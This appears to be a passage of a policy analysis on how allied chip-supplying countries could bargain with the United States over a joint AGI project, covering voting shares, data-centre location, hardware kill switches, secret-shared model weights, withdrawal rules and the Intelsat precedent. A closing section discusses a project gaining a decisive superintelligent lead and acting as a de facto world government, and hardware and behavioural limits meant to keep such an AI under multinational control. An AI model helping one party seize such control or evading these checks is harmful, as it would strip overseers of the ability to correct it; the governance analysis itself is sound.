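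To apply Clark and colleagues' game, suppose the allies would get 10 as ordinary customers of an American project and 40 from their own. Leaving is worth 30 more than staying, so their threat to leave is credible. If leaving also meant losing American protection they valued at 50, they would be 20 worse off and the United States could ignore the threat. They should still be willing to leave if they thought the chance of losing protection was below 60 per cent.

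The United States might hesitate to carry out its threat, particularly against Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes how Taiwan's chip industry gives the United States a strong interest in the island's security, an effect often called the "silicon shield". Abandoning Taiwan would put at risk the factories that American companies need. But withholding chips from those companies would also be risky for Taiwan, because it would remove one of the reasons the United States has to defend it.

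The philosopher William MacAskill gives a longer list of possible threats in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Allied countries could:

- refuse to supply chips, EUV machines or other essential equipment
- supply China instead
- forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects
- close their markets to American AI products
- build their own programme, an "Airbus for AGI", and perhaps threaten to cut corners on safety or sell model weights to China
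- buy as many chips as they can and offer to use them only in an international project
- threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war

Of the economic threats, supplying China would probably worry the United States most. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory that figure could be about 1 per cent by 2028. Korean memory could therefore improve China's position considerably. But South Korea relies on American forces for its defence, so supplying a rival of the United States would be a drastic step to take for a seat on a board. A ban on its researchers working abroad would be easier to announce, but those who had already emigrated might change citizenship in response.

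MacAskill accepts that many of these threats seem unlikely today. He expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close, because a country left out might lose all its power to the one that builds it. He also thinks the threats may not need to be very credible, since his plan would leave the United States in control of most decisions.

The 1/L rule for bluffs supports this last point. In that rule, the lead partner loses 1 by conceding. If the allies ask for something that would lose it only 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.2/L, so with L at 1.5 the lead partner should give way once the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 13 per cent. Larger demands raise the threshold, so a weak threat might win the allies a share of the benefits or advance notice of decisions, but probably not control.

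The allies would also have to act together. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies increase their bargaining power by forming a coalition before they approach the United States. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the United States as preferring separate relations with key European countries, starting with the Netherlands because of ASML. Separate deals would let the United States concede little to the allies it could replace.

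### American pressure over Dutch machines

The United States has already persuaded an ally to restrict one of its most valuable exports. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials objected. When the licence expired in 2019, the Dutch did not renew it, and ASML never shipped the machine.

A wider dispute began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Dutch and Japanese competitors could have taken over some of the lost American sales, so the United States pressed their governments to adopt similar rules. Both governments agreed in outline in January 2023. From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the more advanced of its deep ultraviolet machines, an older type than EUV.

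In October 2023 the United States went further and applied its own licensing rules to two older ASML models when they were going to certain advanced Chinese factories. The United States claims authority over many foreign products that contain American parts or technology, and ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require its own licences for those two models, which returned the decision to The Hague but kept a restriction that Washington had introduced.

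The Dutch concession had a financial cost, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, though partly because Chinese customers rushed to buy what they still could. Pressure was only part of the reason for the concession. The Dutch government gave security reasons of its own and might have restricted some of these exports anyway. The negotiations also took years, and ASML kept selling many older machines to China.

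Each side is exposed to hold-up because its investment depends on the other's. ASML could not build its machines for anyone without American parts, and the companies that make chips for American designers could not expand for long without ASML's machines. The United States could press the Netherlands hard to restrict exports to China because the Dutch stood to lose only part of ASML's revenue by agreeing. They might refuse if the United States demanded that they keep supplying a project that excluded them.

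American controls have also reduced South Korea's alternatives. Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI. New American restrictions then largely closed that market. Korean manufacturers hardly suffered, because American demand grew fast enough to absorb everything they could make. If that demand fell, they would no longer have China as another large market.

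### Pax Silica

The United States and many of these suppliers already belong to Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, lists the seven countries that signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names the Netherlands, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the EU among the members in June. Also in June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on access to AI.

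Taiwan's position is less clear. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan", which matches ITIF's 25 signatories if Taiwan takes part but has not signed. Bean also reports criticism that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico. Belfield relied on Canada, among other countries, for researchers and electricity.

Membership in Pax Silica involves few obligations. The *Pax Silica Declaration* uses the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "intend" to describe cooperation on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology. Signatories will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The text creates no budget, vote, deadline or penalty, and does not mention withdrawal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that the promise of access had no licensing requirements attached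 yet.

In November 2026 ten members went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that they want to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to the two companies that would be hardest to replace, did not sign.

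Pax Silica is therefore not yet a joint strategic project. A member can leave without breaking a promise, but threatening to leave gives it little leverage, because the others would lose only its signature. Its leverage comes from its ability to stop deliveries, which it can do without leaving. The grouping also does little to protect a supplier from the United States, because the promise of access is too vague to enforce. The grouping could still help members coordinate, and its working groups might later produce firmer commitments.

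### How progress in AI changes leverage

Fast growth favours whoever controls deliveries over whoever holds equipment already installed. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a government seized a record-breaking site on its soil, the site would be half the size of the largest one seven months later, but a country that supplies memory can withhold new deliveries every quarter. This advantage would shrink if growth slowed further. Growth has already slowed since 2023, when sales rose roughly sixfold. At that pace, a year's cut-off would have left a partner with 17 per cent of its expected capacity, compared with 40 per cent at the more recent pace.

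Newer chips make a cut-off in deliveries worse for some uses. Epoch estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, because newer hardware suits that work better. At that rate, a partner that missed a year of deliveries would have 22 per cent of the agent capacity it expected.

The strongest bargaining position also moves from one supplier to another. Packaging in Taiwan was the main bottleneck in late 2024, memory replaced it in 2025, and advanced wafers may be scarcer in the next few years as AI chips move to newer processes. Korean memory makers will probably have less leverage once new memory plants open, so they have reason to seek long contracts now. They also have reason not to push too hard, because their customers are choosing where to build future capacity.

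AI might eventually shorten the replacement times in the table by helping engineers design chips, develop materials or improve machines. Whoever has the best models, currently the United States, would benefit first. Factories would still take time to build, so software and research should become replaceable sooner than lithography or fabrication. Allied researchers could lose much of their leverage if AI takes over more of their work, as British scientists did when the Americans no longer needed Britain's early lead.

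The suppliers' leverage also depends on how soon the United States expects a decisive result. If it thinks it needs two more years of chips, it cannot risk a long cut-off. If it expects to succeed within three months, a cut-off would remove only a fifth of its planned capacity, and it may prefer to continue alone. At that point the allies would be most afraid of exclusion and most ready to make threats, but the threats would no longer work. They would do better to negotiate while the United States still needs several years of deliveries, and to secure terms they could enforce afterwards, which Britain failed to do in 1943.

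## Proposed joint AI projects: votes, safeguards and the right to leave

If allied governments negotiated while the United States still needed their chips and machines, they would have to decide what to ask for. Belfield and MacAskill have each designed an American-led project with allied members. In Belfield's design the United States makes the decisions, and its allies can object or leave. MacAskill would also give the allies votes, backed by physical controls over the computers and the models.

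### Consultation and the right to leave

Belfield considers three ways for members to decide: by consensus, by simple majority with one vote each, and by votes that partly depend on contributions, as at the World Bank. He thinks each could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects the American government to decide and to notify or consult its allies. Allies could agree terms before joining, raise concerns later and withdraw at any time. He calls these rights "voice" and "exit", after Hirschman. He argues that because allies could leave, the project would have to act in ways that most of them more or less accepted.

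One of his models is the American F-35 fighter programme. Allies joined in one of three tiers, which differed in how much each partner paid, how much technology it received and how early it got access. In the AI project, the United States would likewise have the greatest access and gain the most. The data centres would be on American soil, and American agencies would secure them.

Under this design, an ally's threat to leave weakens as the project goes on. Suppose an ally promises chips and money worth 10 a year for five years. At the start it can withhold 50, but by the final year only 10, because the other 40 is already in American data centres. Its influence would be greatest in the early years, well before decisions about how to use the finished system. Terms agreed before joining would help only if the allies could enforce them. Britain could not enforce its right of consent over the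 atomic bomb, so it lost that right within five years.

### Who could block a decision

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought is more detailed, although he calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off this list to make it easier for China to join. One or more companies would develop the AI under contract, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

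Votes depend on equity, which MacAskill divides as follows:

- The United States holds 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders together hold 15 per cent.
- Countries "in good standing", which do not train frontier models without permission, share 10 per cent.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries can vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include which company develops the AI, what limits the members place on its behaviour, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and how to amend the treaty.

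The United States can block any decision, because everyone else together has at most 48 per cent. The other eight founders' combined 15 per cent is too little to block a decision, so the rule that six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision matters much more to them. Under that rule, any four founders can block one. If the eight had equal shares, four of them could do this with 7.5 per cent of the equity.

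The count also gives every founder equal weight, although the project would need some much more than others. New Zealand would count for as much as the Netherlands, whose lithography machines nobody else can supply.

How many votes the United States needs from others depends on how much of the equity carries a vote:

| Equity without a vote | American share of the votes | Further equity needed for two thirds |
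|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 14.7 points |
| The 10 points for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Those 10 points and 12 of the 23 for sale | 66.7% | None |
| Everything except the founders' equity | 77.6% | None |

The last row would apply when the project began, if unsold equity did not count and countries in good standing could not vote. Even if those countries could vote, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes. At first, only the count of founders would stop it from making major decisions alone. But the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out that count and requires only two thirds of the votes, so the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone from the start. The omission looks like an oversight, since MacAskill says elsewhere that he wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions.

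The draft also leaves unclear which decisions are major and which are ordinary. It does not list the size or timing of training runs among the major ones, and it does not define deployment. The United States could argue that using a new model inside the project to speed up research is not deployment. As in Hart's example of the coal mine, these omissions favour whoever has the right to decide what the agreement leaves open.

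### Data centres in partner countries

Votes protect the other founders only if the United States respects the result. MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. He would therefore put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries.

If the United States seized the sites on its own soil, it would have half of the project's computing power. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the loss would set it back about nine months, or longer if its former partners stopped supplying chips. This delay could deter the United States if a rival was only a few months behind. It would deter much less if the project had already built the system the United States wanted, because half of the computers might be enough to run that system.

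Each host government would also gain some power over the project. If the eight hosts had equal shares, a host that closed its sites would remove about 6 per cent of the project's computing power, less than a month's growth. If one host had a quarter of the computing power, closing its sites would set the project back nearly four months, and that host could demand better terms, as countries with American military bases have done.

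Spreading the sites widely limits this danger but probably makes electricity more expensive. MacAskill notes that power is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries.

### Shut-off switches

MacAskill would also equip the data centres with "kill switches" that the leaders of all founding members can use. He does not say whether one leader could use them alone or several would have to agree.

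| Founders that must agree to a shutdown | Allies the United States needs on its side to prevent it |
|---|---|
| 1 | All 8 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 9 | None |

If any one founder could stop the project alone, every founder would be well protected against the United States, but each could also hold up the project. Suppose the project is worth 100 if it runs and nothing if it stops. Under the equal-splitting rule, a founder that could stop it would receive 50, even if it had paid for only 2 per cent. Mistakes and reckless leaders would also be a danger. If each founder had a 3 per cent chance of misusing its switch in a given year, at least one of the nine would do so in about one year in four.

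A switch that can pause the project may be more useful to a founder for bargaining than one that shuts it down for good. The other founders might not believe a threat of permanent shutdown, because the founder making it would lose its own share too. A week's pause would do that founder little harm and could still worry the others, especially if they had a rival close behind.

If all nine had to agree, the switches would be useless against the United States, which would refuse. Requiring four founders to agree seems a better compromise, since any four can already block a major decision. It would still add to their power, because they could shut the project down, whereas blocking a vote leaves it running as before.

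The switches could also work the opposite way, stopping the chips unless members keep giving permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks, spread across a chip, each control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs and act as a dead man's switch. Belfield describes a related system in which chips begin a training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically, which he compares to distributing a veto. Under either arrangement, a member could stop the work by doing nothing, and a disagreement would halt the project.

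*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea to rival blocs of states, each able to disable much of the others' computing power by withholding an operating licence. Blocs would also suit MacAskill's project. If the eight smaller founders held one licence jointly, the United States would face one possible veto instead of eight, and none of the eight could demand special terms for its own consent.

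None of this hardware is ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, built-in off-switches remain largely theoretical, and nobody has worked out in detail how several governments would share control of them. New chips take years to design and even longer to replace older ones. The switches would also have to resist tampering by the government hosting the chips. A project that started soon would have to rely mainly on the location of its data centres.

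MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his proposal, he gives an alternative suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only those. A founder with 2 per cent could then threaten only 2 per cent of the project, which would greatly reduce the hold-up problem. But that founder could not stop the United States from using American chips, so this version would protect the smaller founders little better than the location of the data centres already does.

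### Splitting the model weights

MacAskill's last physical safeguard applies to the model weights. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, and at least two thirds of the founders would have to act together to decrypt them. He suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

To see how the method works, suppose the secret is the number 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line y = 5 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 5, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 8), (2, 11) or (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 5. One person alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people out of nine, the person drawing it would use a curve that takes six points to determine instead of a line. Model weights are very large, so the founders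 would probably split only the key that decrypts them.

The United States would hold one part of the key and need five other founders to unlock the weights. Any four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to help or by losing their parts. Six founders could unlock the weights without the United States, although they could not win a vote without it. The United States might therefore insist on a scheme that always required its part, which would give it another veto.

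Splitting the key protects a stored copy better than a model in use. To run the model, a data centre must decrypt the weights, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. The chips would have to hide the weights even from whoever controlled the building. The company that trained the model would also know how to train another. MacAskill's examples of possible contractors are Anthropic and OpenAI, which are American, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. The United States might therefore be able to rebuild the model without decrypting the stored copy.

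Departures would make the weights harder to open. If one founder left and took its part with it, the remaining eight would still need six parts, so any three of them could block access by refusing theirs. After two departures any two could block it, and after three any single founder could. The remaining founders could prevent this by issuing new parts, but six founders would first have to cooperate, so they should do it as soon as a member announces it is leaving.

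### What a departing member could take

MacAskill's draft treaty has no article on withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the rules that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets for such cases. A member can leave if all parties agree. Otherwise, it has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically alters what they still have to do. As with Concorde, the lack of a withdrawal clause favours members that want the others to stay.

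The draft gives ownership of the models to the project, so a departing ally could not lawfully take a copy. But it would still control the land and electricity of any data centre on its territory, and could stop exporting chips or machines. Its researchers could come home with what they had learned. In Belfield's design, the ally would have no data centre to keep and could withhold only its people and future supplies.

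A departing member would lose its votes and its right to buy the most advanced chips. While it remained in good standing, it could still use some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. If it lost that status, the members would cut it off from all AI-related trade. Who is in good standing counts as a major decision, so once the remaining members knew which country was leaving, they could partly decide how much it would lose. New Zealand would have more to fear from being cut off than the Netherlands, because the members could not stop trading with the Netherlands without losing access to its lithography machines.

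The United States would have much more to take with it if it left: half of the data centres, and probably the contractors and most of their staff. MacAskill's safeguards mainly reduce what it would gain by leaving and do little to improve the allies' alternatives. Suppose the United States would get 60 by staying and 80 by leaving with a working system. If locked weights and disabled chips cut the 80 to 50, it would do better to stay. This would give the allies some protection even if they could never build a project of their own.

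### Intelsat and a bargain left open on purpose

MacAskill based his proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains the terms that governments signed in 1964. The United States had 61 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but on fourteen kinds of decision it needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes.

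Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the United States also needed some European support. But on budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the requirement could fall to 8.5 points after 60 days without a decision, and those three countries could supply that many by themselves. The Europeans could delay such a decision for two months but not block it. A similar time limit in an AI project would make hold-up less profitable, although a two-month delay might matter more there than it did for satellites.

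Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the agreement was only interim. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for a commitment to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and was willing to give up influence afterwards in order to start quickly.

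Unlike the parties in most of Hart's examples, the Intelsat governments knew which question they were leaving open. They also agreed that the interim terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them. Those terms favoured the United States, which therefore had little reason to hurry. The governments had aimed for a permanent agreement by January 1970, but it took effect only in February 1973.

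The permanent agreement did reduce American power. After a transition, it ended management by Comsat, the American company that had run the system, and it made room for separate regional systems. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no governor on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however many votes they held. With 40 per cent, the United States could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second. The second route therefore stopped a single powerful member from holding up everyone else, and MacAskill's proposal has no equivalent.

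His draft does copy the interim arrangement, requiring members to agree permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The reason, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), is that institutions for a world with AGI are very hard to design in advance, and people would design them better after more thought and with help from AI.

For the allies, this delay would be much riskier than it was for the Europeans in 1964. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States may not want to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. Growing dominance would also weaken the allies in any later talks. Suppose the joint project is worth 100, and that today the United States could get 60 alone and the allies 10. If the two sides split the remaining 30 equally, the allies receive 25 in total. If AGI then raises what the United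 States could get alone to 98 and reduces what the allies could get alone to nothing, an equal split of the remaining 2 gives the allies 1.

The allies should therefore want permanent terms at the start, or interim terms they could accept indefinitely. MacAskill's draft does not specify what would happen if the members missed the deadline. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived, but the draft does not specify who would appoint it. The Microsoft–OpenAI contract had similar gaps.

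### How much notice

Intelsat let any member leave on three months' notice. Under the interim agreement, a member that left had to pay what it owed and a further sum towards contracts already signed. Under the permanent agreement, it lost its votes as soon as it gave notice but still had to pay its share of commitments made before then. The Republic of China (Taiwan) used its right to leave in 1976. Taking away votes at once stops a departing member from obstructing decisions during its last months. In an AI project, a departing member should probably also lose its shut-off switch and its part of the key as soon as it gives notice.

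Finke proposes four months' notice of withdrawal for a different kind of treaty, in which NATO members and China would limit the computing power used to train AI. In his scenario, a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The signatories need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about a gigawatt was twelve months, but one frontier site was built in about four, and Finke chose the shorter figure. He notes that 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's study have notice periods of four months or less.

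A short notice period protects members that want to leave a treaty of this kind, but in a joint project the notice must also give the remaining members time to replace what the leaver supplied. Four months might be enough for one small data centre, but not for memory plants or lithography machines. Finke's method of basing the notice period on construction times therefore suits joint projects better than his specific figure does.

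MacAskill's proposed project would also limit what its members could train outside it, so it could have two notice periods. A departing member might regain the right to train its own models after four months but have to keep supplying the project for two or three years. Staged payments or a deposit could make the supply obligation easier to enforce.

### Should leaving be easy or hard?

As in other organisations, an easy exit would make governments more willing to join, and it might restrain the United States while the country still needed them. A member could also withdraw its chips and researchers if the project neglected safety.

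There are also good reasons to make leaving hard. Members would invest more in a project they expected to last, and a member that left might use what it had learned to start a rival programme and neglect safety to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt dangerous AI development that would require members to give twelve months' notice before leaving. During that time, the departing member would have to help the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He points to the controversy over past withdrawals, such as North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

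The same exit rule would affect members differently. Easy exit would help the United States most, because it could take a working project with it, whereas most allies would be left with fragments of one. The allies would do better with a rule that made exit harder for a member the more essential its contribution was. The space station agreement set a stricter rule for Canada for this reason, and the United States would probably want one for the Netherlands.

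### Leaving after a decisive lead

All this assumes that the project still has rivals or needs its members. Forethought considers a scenario in which AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. The first project to build it might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers and prevent anyone else from building a similar system. It would then be a world government in practice.

A lead that looks modest today could become decisive if AI sped up AI research. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leader's research sped up tenfold seven months before its rival's did, the leader would make nearly six years' progress at the old pace in those seven months.

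A threat to leave such a project would meet neither of Clark and colleagues' conditions. The departing member would have nowhere better to go, since it would join the countries under the project's power. The project would not need the member once AI could do the work of the member's researchers and design new factories. An outside country might still threaten war or refuse to supply chip components, but Forethought observes that a coalition that included the whole supply chain would have less to fear from such threats. By joining, the allies would therefore strengthen the project and weaken the threats they could later make against it.

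Partners' votes might still matter after the option to leave had lost its value, but only if whoever controlled the system obeyed the results. The switches and split weights would help until the United States could build new chips and retrain the model, which superintelligence might let it do quickly.

MacAskill's draft contains another safeguard that does not depend on any member's outside option. The members would set limits on the AI's behavior to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. If the limits worked, the AI would refuse to help one founder take control from the others, even if that founder held all the computers. Developers cannot yet reliably train such limits into a model, and the founders would need a way to check that nobody had secretly changed them. Allies that expect a decisive lead should still care more about who writes and verifies these limits than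 about the right to withdraw.

An international project may never gain a decisive lead. In a footnote to the version in Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about such a project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up software research only modestly. Competitors could then keep up, the project would still need new chips every year, and a supplier's threat to leave would still matter.
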